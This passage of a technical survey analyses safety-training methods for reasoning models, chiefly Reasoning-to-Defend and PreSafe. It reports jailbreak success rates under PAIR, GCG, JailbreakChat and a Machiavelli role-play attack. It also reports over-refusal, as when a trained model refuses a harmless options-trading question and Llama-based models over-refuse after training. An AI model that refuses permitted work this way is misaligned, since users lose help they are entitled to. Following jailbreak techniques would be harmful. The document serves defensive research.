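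The two traces already differ before the key sentence. The SafeKey model restates the task as figuring out how to respond to a user's query about someone else's credit card, while the SFT model restates it as figuring out how someone might use another person's card without getting caught. When Yamaguchi and colleagues made almost exactly this change in their identity-theft prompt, the outcome reversed. In this example, the restatement may therefore have settled the outcome before either model reached its key sentence. Swapping only the key sentences would leave that difference in place, so an experiment would need to swap the restatements too.

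## Reasoning-to-Defend and the safety tag after each reasoning step

SafeKey has to find the decisive sentence in a model's ordinary reasoning trace before it can apply its losses. *Reasoning-to-Defend* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this search by training models to write a safety verdict after every reasoning step. Researchers at Beihang University, Baidu and Zhongguancun Laboratory released the method in February 2025 and presented it that November at EMNLP, where SafeKey also appeared.

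After each reasoning step, the model judges the step's safety with a pivot token, which is one of three tags. [SAFE] marks the step as harmless. [UNSAFE] marks it as harmful and means that the model should change its strategy. [RETHINK] means that the reasoning may be becoming unsafe. Tagging every step could in principle let the model notice unsafe reasoning and abandon it before it writes the answer.

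### Distilling tagged traces

The six main test models were chat models that don't reason before they answer: Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. They learned to reason by distillation from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had itself learned from DeepSeek-R1's output. This teacher model received 52,000 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset and 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, each with an instruction to put a tag after every sentence. In the paper's printed examples, the tags usually come after a short paragraph instead.

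The teacher's tags weren't much use because most of them were [RETHINK], so the team ran a Llama Guard model over each step to correct them. Llama Guard has no label for [RETHINK], and the paper doesn't explain how this stage handled those tags. The ones in the finished data are presumably left over from the teacher.

Only 1% of the 52,520 examples are harmful requests, compared with about half in STAR-1. Training is one pass of about 1,640 updates with a batch size of 32, so a harmful example appears about once every three updates. If traces are of similar length and only harmful requests lead to [UNSAFE] or [RETHINK], these two tags make up at most about 1% of all tags, and a model that always wrote [SAFE] would nearly always match its training data.

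The distillation loss also differs a little from the ordinary SFT loss. For a trace of $T_R$ tokens $r_t$ and an answer of $T_A$ tokens $a_t$, the team's formula amounts to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} = -\frac{1}{T_R}\sum_{t=1}^{T_R}\log p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) \;-\; \frac{1}{T_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T_A}\log p_\theta(a_t \mid x, r, a_{<t})$$

The loss averages the trace and the answer separately, so they carry equal weight whatever their lengths. With a trace of 300 tokens and a refusal of 30, each refusal token counts ten times as much as a trace token. If all tokens have about the same loss, the refusal accounts for half of the total, compared with 9% under the ordinary loss. Zhu and colleagues present the formula as a consequence of conditional probability, but conditional probability doesn't require dividing by the two lengths. This division gives the refusal a good deal of weight, and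 none of their experiments varies it.

### The contrastive pivot loss

To make the tags more accurate, the team adds a loss that they call Contrastive Pivot Optimization. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct tag at the end of a step, and $p_-$ the probability that it gives to the "opposite" tag. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pivot}} = -\log \sigma(\log p_+ - \log p_-)$$

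where $\sigma$ is the same function as in a probe, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. Substituting the difference of logarithms gives

$$\sigma(\log p_+ - \log p_-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\log p_+ - \log p_-)}} = \frac{1}{1 + p_-/p_+} = \frac{p_+}{p_+ + p_-}$$

The loss is therefore the cost of a two-way choice between the correct tag and its opposite, and the rest of the vocabulary drops out. The ordinary token loss, $-\log p_+$, splits neatly into this choice and a remainder:

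$$-\log p_+ = \underbrace{-\log(p_+ + p_-)}_{\text{writing one of the two tags at all}} \;+\; \underbrace{-\log\frac{p_+}{p_+ + p_-}}_{\text{choosing the correct one}}$$

Two cases with the same ratio between the tags show the difference:

| $p_+$ | $p_-$ | Ordinary token loss | Cost of writing either tag | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.405 |
| 0.06 | 0.03 | 2.81 | 2.41 | 0.405 |

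When the tags have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.03, the model hasn't yet learned to end a step with a tag. Most of the ordinary loss comes from this failure, which the contrastive loss doesn't penalize. When the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30, the model has learned the format, and the two losses are close.

The contrastive loss repeats a term that is already in the distillation loss, and its main effect is to raise that term's weight. In a 300-token trace with five tags, each tag has a weight of 1/300 in the distillation loss. The team gives no coefficient for the contrastive loss, but if the software averages it over the five tags, it adds a weight of 1/5 to each tag, which is sixty times as much. The team didn't run a control with the ordinary token loss on the tags at the same extra weight, which would show whether the contrast itself matters.

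The loss also acts on hidden states, much as SafeKey's heads do. Suppose that each tag is a single token. The model scores every possible next token by multiplying the last-layer hidden state $h$ with a vector $u$ that belongs to that token, and turns the scores into probabilities. In $\log p_+ - \log p_-$ everything cancels except the two tags' scores, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pivot}} = -\log \sigma\big((u_+ - u_-)^\top h\big)$$

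This is logistic regression on the hidden state at the end of the step, with $u_+ - u_-$ as the weights. Unlike SafeKey's heads, this classifier is part of the model's output layer and stays in use, since the model writes the tag into the trace and can use it in later steps. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* applies the contrast to the hidden states instead of the written text, using reinforcement learning to separate safe traces from unsafe ones.

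### The opposite of [RETHINK]

A two-way choice is awkward with three tags. Reasoning-to-Defend defines $p_-$ only as the probability of "the opposite token". The opposite of [SAFE] is naturally [UNSAFE], but neither the main text nor the appendix specifies the opposite of [RETHINK].

The choice of opposite tag affects what the model learns. Suppose the correct tag is [UNSAFE] and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, with 0.4 for [RETHINK] and 0.1 for [SAFE]. If [SAFE] is the opposite, the loss is $-\log(0.5/0.6) = 0.18$. If [RETHINK] is the opposite, the loss is $-\log(0.5/0.9) = 0.59$. With [SAFE] as the opposite, the loss is small even when the model splits its probability between the two warning tags, which seems harmless because both should make it more careful. If [RETHINK] were also paired with [SAFE], the loss would train the model only to choose between warning and no warning.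 The team may equally have applied the loss only to steps where the guard model gave a clear label.

### Attack success on JailbreakBench

The team used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench (the JBB-Behaviors set that SafeKey also used) and attacked with three kinds of jailbreak. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request until the target model complies. GCG appends a string that looks like gibberish, chosen by a search algorithm. JailbreakChat is a collection of role-play prompts written by people. The team calls these attacks transferred, which normally means that the attacker prepared the prompts against other models and didn't adapt them to the one being tested.

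The table gives attack success rates, as judged by Llama Guard 3. Each cell lists the rate for the original model, then for the same model after Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, a fine-tuning method that mixes safety examples into ordinary instruction data, and then after Reasoning-to-Defend.

| Model | PAIR | GCG | JailbreakChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52% / 2% / 1% | 36% / 2% / 2% | 46% / 7% / 4% |
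| Qwen2-7B | 62% / 0% / 0% | 68% / 1% / 0% | 92% / 0% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% / 0% / 0% | 90% / 41% / 0% | 32% / 0% / 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% / 46% / 11% | 53% / 43% / 5% | 66% / 32% / 17% |
| Vicuna-7B | 52% / 12% / 4% | 28% / 4% / 0% | 92% / 31% / 37% |
| Vicuna-13B | 38% / 1% / 2% | 89% / 16% / 0% | 98% / 31% / 12% |

Reasoning-to-Defend lowers the average over all 18 combinations from 61.1% to 5.3%, a drop of about 56 percentage points that Zhu and colleagues report as "56%". Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, which uses no reasoning, lowers it to 14.9%. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, the two trained versions differ by at most 3 points, so reasoning and tags add little there. They help most on Mistral-7B and on Qwen2.5-14B under GCG. Safety-Tuned LLaMAs does better on Vicuna-7B with JailbreakChat prompts, where Reasoning-to-Defend still lets through 37%.

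Defences that work by prompting alone also come fairly close. The team tested several on four of the models, including Intention Analysis, which has the model analyse the purpose of a request before responding. The average attack success rate over the three attacks was 8.7% with Intention Analysis and 6.8% with Reasoning-to-Defend on the same four models. Intention Analysis had the lower rate on Mistral-7B under PAIR (8% against 11%) and on Vicuna-7B under JailbreakChat (32% against 37%). Much of the protection may therefore come from having the model consider the request's purpose, whatever the format.

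### HarmBench, and questions about the judge

HarmBench has 400 harmful requests and uses its own classifier as the judge. The team tested four attacks on it, all of which use a language model to write readable jailbreak prompts. The success rate of the ZeroShot attack fell from 9–44% in the untrained models to 0–5% after training, and that of FewShot fell from 2–49% to 1–6%. PAIR and AutoDAN, which searches for stealthy prompts automatically, remained more effective, at around 10% on average after training.

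These results help address a weakness in the JailbreakBench figures. Llama Guard corrected the tags in the training data, and the same or a later Llama Guard model judged the trained models' responses, so both stages could miss the same kinds of harm. HarmBench's classifier wasn't used in training, so this overlap can't explain the large drop there.

Some of JailbreakBench's requests also come from AdvBench, the source of all the harmful training examples, and Zhu and colleagues don't report removing the shared ones. A model might then recognise a disguised request because it learned to refuse the same request in training. But the disguise was still new to it, since AdvBench contains plain harmful requests, and attacks also failed often on HarmBench, whose requests were collected separately. The overlap probably improved the JailbreakBench rates somewhat, but it is unlikely to be the main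 reason for them.

Reasoning-to-Defend defines attack success as the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of inputs, but doesn't state whether a "response" includes the reasoning trace, or whether the team removed passages the model had tagged [UNSAFE] before judging. This matters because a tagged trace can contain harmful material by design. In the paper's main example, a jailbreak prompt tells the model to act as Niccolo Machiavelli in a hypothetical story and asks how to hurt people. The model's trace lists physical assault and weapons as possible methods, tags the step [UNSAFE], and then refuses. A judge who reads only the final answer would see only a refusal. SafeKey's judge read the trace together with the answer, so attack success rates from the two papers may differ for this reason alone.

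### Over-refusal on XSTest

XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones that resemble them. A larger Qwen model sorted each response into full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. After training, Qwen2.5-14B fully complied with 12 more of the 250 harmless prompts, a gain of 4.8 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues report that Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B hardly lost any compliance, while all three models refused more of the harmful prompts. They also write that Qwen2-7B's full-refusal rate on harmful prompts "drops" by more than 50%, which must be a slip, because they offer it as evidence of better safety.

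The published results cover only those three models. An earlier version of the paper also included results for Llama-3-8B and the two Vicuna models, which are built on Llama, and noted that these models may be prone to over-refusing after training. The team attributed this to a high proportion of refusals in the models' original training data. Both versions conclude that the method doesn't lead to over-refusal, but the team's own evidence suggests otherwise for three of the six chat models.

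Llama-3-8B has some of the lowest attack success rates in the JailbreakBench table, but this may be partly because it refuses more readily in general. The Qwen models are better evidence that the training improved judgement, since their attack success rates on JailbreakBench fell to zero with little loss of compliance on harmless prompts.

One of the harmless prompts asks how to "strangle options" to make money. A strangle is an options trading strategy in which the investor buys two options with different strike prices. The trained model called the question "a bit concerning", got the definition of the strategy wrong, and tagged the step [RETHINK]. In the next step it brought up insider trading and wrote [UNSAFE]. It then wrote two [SAFE] steps about steering the user towards ethical investing, and refused. Here the repeated checks gave the model more chances to persuade itself to refuse.

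The training modestly reduced performance on other tasks. All six chat models scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with drops ranging from 0.2 points for Llama-3-8B to 3.2 points for Qwen2-7B.

### Removing the tags and the contrastive loss

The team trained four of the chat models again without the contrastive loss, and once more without the tags, so that only the plain reasoning traces remained. These runs allow a rough division of the gain. The figures below are attack success rates on JailbreakBench, averaged over the three attacks:

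| Model | Untrained | Traces without tags | Traces with tags | Tags and contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 4.3% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 74.0% | 12.7% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.0% | 25.3% | 18.7% | 11.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 57.3% | 44.3% | 31.3% | 13.7% |
| Mean | 57.3% | 21.7% | 15.3% | 6.8% |

On average, plain traces account for about 70% of the reduction, the tags for 13% and the contrastive loss for 17%. The split varies a lot between models: traces alone give Llama-3-8B about 95% of its improvement, but Vicuna-7B only 30%. On JailbreakChat prompts, Vicuna-7B without tags still answered 82% of the time, only slightly below the untrained model's 92%.

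Leaving out the contrastive loss raised attack success in nine of the 12 comparisons on chat models, didn't change it in two and lowered it in one, so the effect isn't consistent, although Zhu and colleagues write that it "consistently" raises attack success. The largest increase was 23 points, from 4% to 27% for Vicuna-7B under PAIR, which is far too large to be chance with 100 prompts for each figure. Differences of 3 or 4 points, such as Mistral-7B's rise from 11% to 15% under PAIR, could be noise. Mistral-7B's GCG rate stayed at 5% without the loss. On Llama-3-8B, the PAIR rate stayed at 1% without the loss and fell to 0% when the tags were removed as well, while the GCG rate fell from 2% to 1% without the loss.

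The contrastive loss seems to help models that are still easy to attack after distillation, but it has no measurable effect on Llama-3-8B, which had almost no room to improve. By contrast, SafeKey's experiment with extra weight on the key sentence did not improve the average over three models. The results may differ because the training targets come from different sources. A key sentence comes from the same trace as the text around it, and the model soon learns to predict it on the training prompts. The safety tag is a separate guard model's judgement of the step, so the model being trained has to learn something about harm to predict it.

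The teacher wrote the traces under an instruction to change strategy after [UNSAFE], and deleting the tags leaves that change in place. The ablation therefore measures what the tag adds to a trace that already includes the correction.

The trained models also seem to need little of the trace when they answer. Zhu and colleagues applied the method to three models that already reason, and also tested versions whose reasoning they cut short, so that responses averaged about 30 words. On average, the three attacks succeeded 49.8% of the time against the untrained models, 7.2% against the trained models with full reasoning, and 11.2% against the trained models with shortened reasoning. The shortened versions kept about nine tenths of the gain, although they had almost no reasoning steps left in which a tag could redirect them. Zhu and colleagues remark that the models stay very safe "even without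 genuine reasoning". In these models, at least, most of the effect of the training seems to be available close to the prompt.

### An added tag compared with a natural sentence

A tag is easier to study than a key sentence because it has a fixed form and appears at the end of a step. A program can find it and replace it exactly, without GPT-4o or a hand check. But SafeKey's key sentence occurs in traces from models that never had SafeKey's training, and its claimed link to the outcome describes how those models behave. Chat models without Reasoning-to-Defend's training don't write [UNSAFE] after their reasoning steps. If the tags do control refusal in the trained models, this shows that training can install such a control, but not where the decision occurs in ordinary traces.

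The tag also rates only the text of one step, not whether the model will refuse. The paper prints seven full responses, four of them refusals. All four refusals end with steps tagged [SAFE], because a plan to decline politely is itself harmless. A warning tag earlier in the trace is a better sign of the outcome. Each refusal contains at least one [RETHINK] or [UNSAFE], while the three answers, two of them to harmful prompts, contain only [SAFE]. Since the team selected these examples, they are at most evidence that warning tags and refusals occur together.

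The examples also suggest that the tag may come too late to have much effect on the decision. In each of the four refusals, the model states a concern before it writes its first warning tag. Asked where to buy weed, the trained model first writes that this is "a tricky one" and against its guidelines, and only then writes [RETHINK]. The tag could simply repeat a judgment the model has already made. If the model misjudges the request, the tag can be wrong too. In one failure, a prompt asks for a blog post on how an attacker might install ransomware on a cash machine, and the model skips the reasoning trace, starts on the post and tags its passages [SAFE].

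The replacement test that SafeKey lacks would be simple to run on a tag. The researcher would stop the model after a step, write [SAFE] or [UNSAFE] in place of its own tag, and compare how often the model refuses after each. If the two rates are equal, the tag only reflects a decision, and better tags can't by themselves make the model safer. If the rates differ greatly, the model uses the tag, and a loss that corrects the tag can directly affect the answer. The ablation can't distinguish these cases, because the loss on the tags also changes the hidden states and could make the model refuse more often even after [SAFE]. Vicuna-7B would be the best model for this test, because its attack success rate under PAIR depends heavily on the contrastive loss.

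## PreSafe and a refusal head trained on the prompt before reasoning starts

PreSafe trains a model to decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues proposed it in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (March 2026), after comparing the same models with reasoning switched on and off.

### Safety with reasoning on and off

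The comparison covers three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. GPT-4o-mini judged their responses to three sets of harmful prompts. The last column gives the share of problems they solved from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students.

| Model | Reasoning | StrongREJECT attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | HarmBench attack success | AIME solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | on | 70.9% | 79.6% | 68.8% | 50.0% |
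| 7B | off | 3.1% | 24.8% | 11.2% | 19.3% |
| 8B | on | 32.3% | 71.1% | 65.0% | 40.0% |
| 8B | off | 3.6% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 14.0% |
| 14B | on | 53.7% | 66.8% | 49.0% | 56.7% |
| 14B | off | 0.5% | 14.5% | 4.0% | 21.1% |

Switching reasoning off cut attack success by 29 to 68 percentage points, but it also cut the AIME score by more than half. Chen and colleagues conclude that these models can still recognise harmful requests and that reasoning suppresses this ability. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a matching pattern inside the same models, where a signal linked to refusal stays strong while the model processes the prompt and drops at the first token it writes.

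Chen and colleagues didn't measure how often the models refuse harmless requests with reasoning off, so part of the gap could be a general readiness to refuse. When they cut the limit on trace length from 1,024 tokens to a handful, attack success on StrongREJECT fell fairly steadily. On WildJailbreak it stayed high down to a limit of 32 tokens and dropped sharply only when the trace was almost gone, so a trace about as long as a restatement of the query is enough for most of the harm. Longer traces aren't always less safe, though. *SafeChain* (2025) had already reported that R1 models were safest with an empty trace, but also that making them think for longer than usual improved safety over the default.

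The gap is much smaller in models whose developers built in a switch to turn reasoning on or off, such as Alibaba's open Qwen3 family. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two modes at four model sizes, judging only the final answers. Reasoning raised the share of unsafe answers from 47.1% to 52.8% at 0.6 billion parameters, from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion, from 16.4% to 18.9% at 4 billion and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion. The increase was statistically significant at every size except the largest.

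Other comparisons of Qwen3 disagree about how the effect of reasoning on safety varies with model size. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) used 2,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts with Llama Guard as judge, and found more harmful answers with reasoning on at every size, with the widest gap in the largest model. In *SafeRBench* (2025), reasoning made the 0.6B and 235B models riskier but mid-sized models safer. Ri and colleagues also included harmless prompts. In their four models, 70% to 97% of prompts had the same majority outcome with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, three of the models tended to comply more, GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more, and none improved on both harmful and harmless prompts.

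The difference is probably because Qwen3 was trained in both thinking and non-thinking modes, while DeepSeek's distilled models learned from responses that contain traces. If so, an empty trace is unusual for the distilled models, and the large gap is more typical of them than of reasoning models in general.

### From a teacher's refusals to soft labels

PreSafe first records whether a safe model, the teacher, refuses each prompt in a set. For the main experiments, Chen and colleagues used both the 7B distilled model with reasoning off and DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, as teachers. They don't explain how they combined the two models' decisions.

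They then trained a classifier to predict these refusals from the prompt alone. The classifier is BERT, an older and much smaller language model that reads text rather than writing it, with one linear layer on top. It outputs a probability of refusal $r$, which serves as a soft label, a target between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. The classifier can label new prompts without running the teacher again, but this saved little because its training data was already about half the size of the full set.

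The reasoning model gets an auxiliary head built like the two that Zhou and colleagues used for SafeKey, except that it averages the last-layer hidden states over the prompt alone. The head's loss on one prompt is the cross-entropy between its estimate $s$ and the soft label $r$, and PreSafe adds it to the SFT loss with a weight of 0.5:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{head}} = -\big[r\log s + (1-r)\log(1-s)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{head}}$$

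Suppose that the classifier gives a prompt a refusal probability of 0.9 and the head's estimate is 0.6. The head loss is

$$-(0.9\log 0.6 + 0.1\log 0.4) = 0.460 + 0.092 = 0.55$$

which adds 0.28 to the total. With a soft label the loss can't reach zero. Its minimum is 0.33, at $s = 0.9$, so only 0.22 of the 0.55 is an error that training can remove. The derivative of the loss with respect to the head's score, before $\sigma$ turns it into a probability, is $s - r = -0.3$. A hard label of 1 would give $-0.4$ and would keep pushing the score up after the estimate had passed 0.9. On a doubtful prompt with $r = 0.5$, the soft label holds the head at even odds, where a hard label would force it to take a side.

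The SFT loss meanwhile trains the model to answer harmless prompts correctly after a reasoning trace and to refuse harmful prompts without one. Both refusals shown in the paper open with the same two stock sentences, so on harmful prompts the model probably has to learn only whether to begin the refusal.

### Training data and attack results

GPT-5 generated the training prompts, about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless. Its instructions asked for harmful requests of one or two sentences on subjects such as weapons, hacking, fraud and drugs. They also asked for a range of pretexts, including film scripts, novels, research and hypothetical questions, so the training set contains disguised requests as well as plain ones. The team fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added parameters. Training made two passes over the data at a batch size of 64,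 or about 250 updates.

The six models are the three distilled ones, the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Skywork-OR1-7B. The team compared PreSafe with several defences, such as a model fine-tuned by the SafeChain method on DeepSeek-R1's safe responses with their reasoning traces, and Erase-and-Check, which deletes parts of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. The table shows the lowest and highest attack success rates among the six models, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge.

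| Test | Undefended | SafeChain | Erase-and-Check | PreSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 44.4–69.1% | 23.5–53.1% | 3.7–8.6% | 0.0–3.7% |
| GCG | 26.2–52.5% | 19.2–35.4% | 4.0–9.1% | 0.0–6.1% |
| JailbreakChat | 61.6–88.7% | 27.5–56.6% | 52.6–70.6% | 0.0–3.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 26.0–67.0% | 38.8–51.6% | 18.8–22.1% | 2.9–7.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 51.2–64.4% | 36.8–48.0% | 25.2–30.4% | 14.0–24.8% |

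The PAIR percentages are all multiples of 1/81, so PreSafe's worst result on that attack, 3.7%, probably means three prompts succeeded. All three JailbreakBench attacks were transferred from other models, and the team did not search for new attacks on the finished models. WildJailbreak prompts, which are disguised in more varied ways, still succeed against PreSafe about one time in seven to one in four. Erase-and-Check comes fairly close to PreSafe on WildJailbreak without changing the model.

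PreSafe also works on Qwen3, where it cut PAIR's success rate from 58.0% to 1.2% on the 4B model and from 61.7% to 0.0% on the 8B model. Latif and colleagues found only small differences between Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes at these sizes, so PreSafe's gains probably don't depend on recovering an ability that reasoning had suppressed.

The size of the drop depends on the judge. The untrained 8B model's attack success on StrongREJECT was 52.9% when judged by DeepSeek-V3.2 and 32.3% when judged by GPT-4o-mini. Chen and colleagues describe the difference between the two judges as around 10%, though here it is 20.6 points. They chose DeepSeek-V3.2 for its 92.8% "accuracy", which is how often it agreed with the majority vote of four candidate judges, including itself.

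The results also depend on how the software samples. The team tested at a temperature of 0.6, a setting that makes likely tokens likelier than the model's own probabilities would. Suppose that the model's first token either opens a refusal, with probability $p$, or opens a trace. At temperature $T$ the probability of refusing becomes

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $T = 0.6$ this is 0.975. The team also sampled only from the smallest set of tokens that together reach 95% probability. If the software applies that limit after the temperature, as it usually does, the trace opening is excluded, and a 10% chance of starting to reason becomes zero. Decisions that rest on one token are unusually sensitive to these settings. In the team's tests, attack success on WildJailbreak rose markedly once the temperature exceeded 0.8.

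### How much the head adds to direct refusals

To isolate the head, Chen and colleagues trained the 7B distilled model with the same data and a head weight of zero:

| Training of the 7B model | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 64.4% |
| SFT with direct refusals | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| SFT with direct refusals, and the head | 5.4% | 18.8% |

On StrongREJECT, direct refusals account for 54.8 of the 60.6 points gained, or 90%. On WildJailbreak, they account for only 10.8 of 45.6 points, or 24%, and the head accounts for the rest. That remainder is about 87 of 250 prompts, far more than chance would explain, though the team ran the ablation on only one model.

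The split makes sense for StrongREJECT because its plain requests resemble much of the training data. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* likewise found that short or template-based reasoning can make models about as safe as long reasoning does.

The head's large effect on jailbreaks is harder to explain, because its labels seem to repeat what the SFT targets already contain. For a harmful prompt, the head's label is a high refusal probability and the SFT target is a refusal. One possible reason for the effect is that the head's loss gives more weight to the decision to refuse or comply. Suppose that a refusal has 40 tokens and a harmless response, with its trace, has 1,000. A typical batch of 64 prompts then contains 40 refusals and 24 harmless responses, or 25,600 target tokens. If the software averages the SFT loss over tokens, the first token of a response, where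 the model either refuses or starts to reason, has a weight of 1/25,600. The head's loss gives the same prompt a weight of 0.5/64, which is 200 times as large.

SafeKey's control is a reason not to rely on this explanation, since putting extra weight on the key sentence didn't make those models safer. The equivalent control for PreSafe would leave out the head and put the extra weight on the first response token. Without that control, the benefit could come from the weight, the soft labels, or training every prompt state rather than only the last one, which produces the first token.

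Another ablation removed both the classifier and the head. Chen and colleagues instead trained the model with reasoning on to match the next-token distributions of the same model with reasoning off, using KL divergence as the loss. This improved safety only a little, which they take as evidence that a model needs the decision itself as a training signal. That seems reasonable, because a loss spread over every token mostly rewards matching the wording.

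When each distilled model's only teacher was its own reasoning-off mode, some models became safer than their teachers. The 14B model's attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 14.5% with reasoning off, and 1.8% with reasoning on after PreSafe. On HarmBench, each PreSafe model also had a lower rate than its teacher. Copying the teacher's decisions can't explain this advantage, so it must come from elsewhere in the training. The most likely source is the SFT targets, which are refusals for harmful prompts even where the teacher would have answered.

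### Where the weights changed

Chen and colleagues also looked for the effect of the head inside two of the models, the 7B and the 8B. For each weight matrix $W$, they computed how far training had moved it relative to its original size:

$$r(W) = \frac{\lVert W^{(1)} - W^{(0)} \rVert}{\lVert W^{(0)} \rVert + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The largest changes were in the deeper layers, in the parts of the feed-forward blocks that expand and gate features, while the attention weights moved little. The team attributes this pattern to the head, and argues that its gradients led the model to encode more information about safety in the prompt's hidden states.

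However, the analysis compares only weights, not hidden states. The SFT loss may produce the same pattern. The team could have checked this with the model trained with a head weight of zero, but doesn't report that model's weight changes. Fitting a probe to the prompt states of both models would have tested the claim more directly.

### Harmless requests and reasoning scores

In the over-refusal test, models trained with PreSafe refused 7.0% to 13.8% of 500 everyday instructions from Alpaca. The largest rise was on the 7B distilled model, from 4.0% to 11.4%, while the rate fell on both Qwen3 models. The reported rate of 16.8% for Qwen3-4B before PreSafe training is implausibly high for ordinary requests, and the judge may have counted other failures as refusals.

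Alpaca is also an easy test, because few of its prompts look dangerous. *ThinkSafe* (2026) includes a direct-refusal baseline, trained on refusals with a fixed thinking trace, that made Qwen3-0.6B refuse 83.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts and lowered its average reasoning score from 44.95% to 40.62%. PreSafe's harmless examples keep their traces, which may protect against such damage, but the team didn't run XSTest.

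The paper summarises the balance between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones with an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are correct. The 7B model refuses 94.6% of the 313 StrongREJECT prompts and 11.4% of the 500 harmless ones, or about 296 correct refusals and 57 mistaken ones, for an F1 of 88.9%. This score depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in the test. If one request in a hundred were harmful, only about one refusal in thirteen would be correct at the same refusal rates.

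The training did little harm to reasoning. On the 7B model, the AIME score fell from 50.0% to 46.0%, about one problem out of 30, while MATH-500 rose from 89.8% to 90.7% and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 42.2% to 46.3%. AIME fell by 7.4 points on the 14B model and rose by 7.3 on the 8B model. Training on direct refusals also takes less time because they are short. In *Safety Tax* (2025), fine-tuning a 32B model on SafeChain's longer responses took 1.47 times as long as fine-tuning it on direct refusals.

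### Reading the prompt or the model's restatement

PreSafe's head averages over the prompt alone, while one of SafeKey's two heads reads only the model's restatement of the request. PreSafe thus assumes that the model can decide from the prompt whether to refuse, before it writes anything. SafeKey assumes that restating the request makes its purpose clearer, and that the model can decide afterwards.

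A hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position. Suppose a 300-token jailbreak tells a story and makes its harmful request in the last 30 tokens. The first 270 hidden states can't reflect the request, yet they make up 90% of the average that PreSafe's head would read. The states at the restatement can reflect it, because they all come after the whole prompt. PreSafe's training prompts are only a sentence or two long, so this problem is mild during training, but the model may learn less about spotting a request at the end of a long story. Ri and colleagues found that hidden states predict the outcome weakly through most of the prompt and much better near its end, which suggests that a head on the last few prompt tokens would capture the signal better than a head on the average.

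SafeKey's heads are trained to predict whether a request is harmful, while PreSafe's head is trained to predict how likely a teacher is to refuse it. PreSafe's labels therefore reflect the teacher's mistakes and its tendency to over-refuse.

Yamaguchi and colleagues showed that holding the trace fixed changes how often a model refuses, so reasoning models don't ordinarily decide every case before they begin to write. PreSafe tries to make them do so. All the traces in its training data belong to harmless prompts and lead to an answer, so a model that fails to refuse at once has no example of refusing partway through a trace. PreSafe is designed to make immediate refusal more likely, but it could also make refusal less likely once a trace has begun. Chen and colleagues report only the total refusal rate, which doesn't separate immediate refusals from later ones. That is enough to show that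 the model is safer on their benchmarks, but if software forced every response to open with a trace, the model could only refuse later.

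## Putting more of the loss on decisive tokens and segments

PreSafe's head acts on the prompt, before the model writes anything. A more direct approach is to find the tokens that matter in the response and weight them more heavily in the loss. SafeKey tried this with the key sentence in a control experiment and gained nothing, but its team had picked that sentence by reading traces. Some other teams pick tokens by intervention, and others by correlation, for instance by choosing tokens that a safety-trained model writes more often than a model without safety training.

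Most of this work doesn't concern reasoning models deciding whether to refuse. The interventions on single tokens come from studies of mathematics, code and exam questions. PACT, which compares two models, protects chat models that write no reasoning trace, and the clearest results on diluted loss come from a guardrail that labels prompts. Alignment-Weighted DPO is closer to the subject, but it starts from ordinary models and first teaches them to write a trace.

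### Swapping a token and letting the model continue

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Microsoft, 2024) describes an early method of this kind, pivotal token search. For a question with a checkable answer, the method estimates the probability of success after a given prefix of a solution by sampling many continuations and counting how many are correct. This probability is the $q_t$ used earlier for refusal, with "correct" in place of "refuses". The search compares the probability at the two ends of a passage. If it changes by less than a set gap (0.2 in the report's illustration), the search drops the passage. Otherwise it splits the passage in two and repeats, down to single tokens. It can miss tokens whose effects cancel within a passage, but every token it finds changes the probability of success.

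In the illustration, the word "negative" moves a mathematics solution from likely failure to likely success, and a later "(a)" puts it at risk again. The model had given "(a)" a probability of only 0.12, so training on the whole solution as a good example would push the model strongly towards producing that risky token.

Microsoft used the tokens it found for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$:

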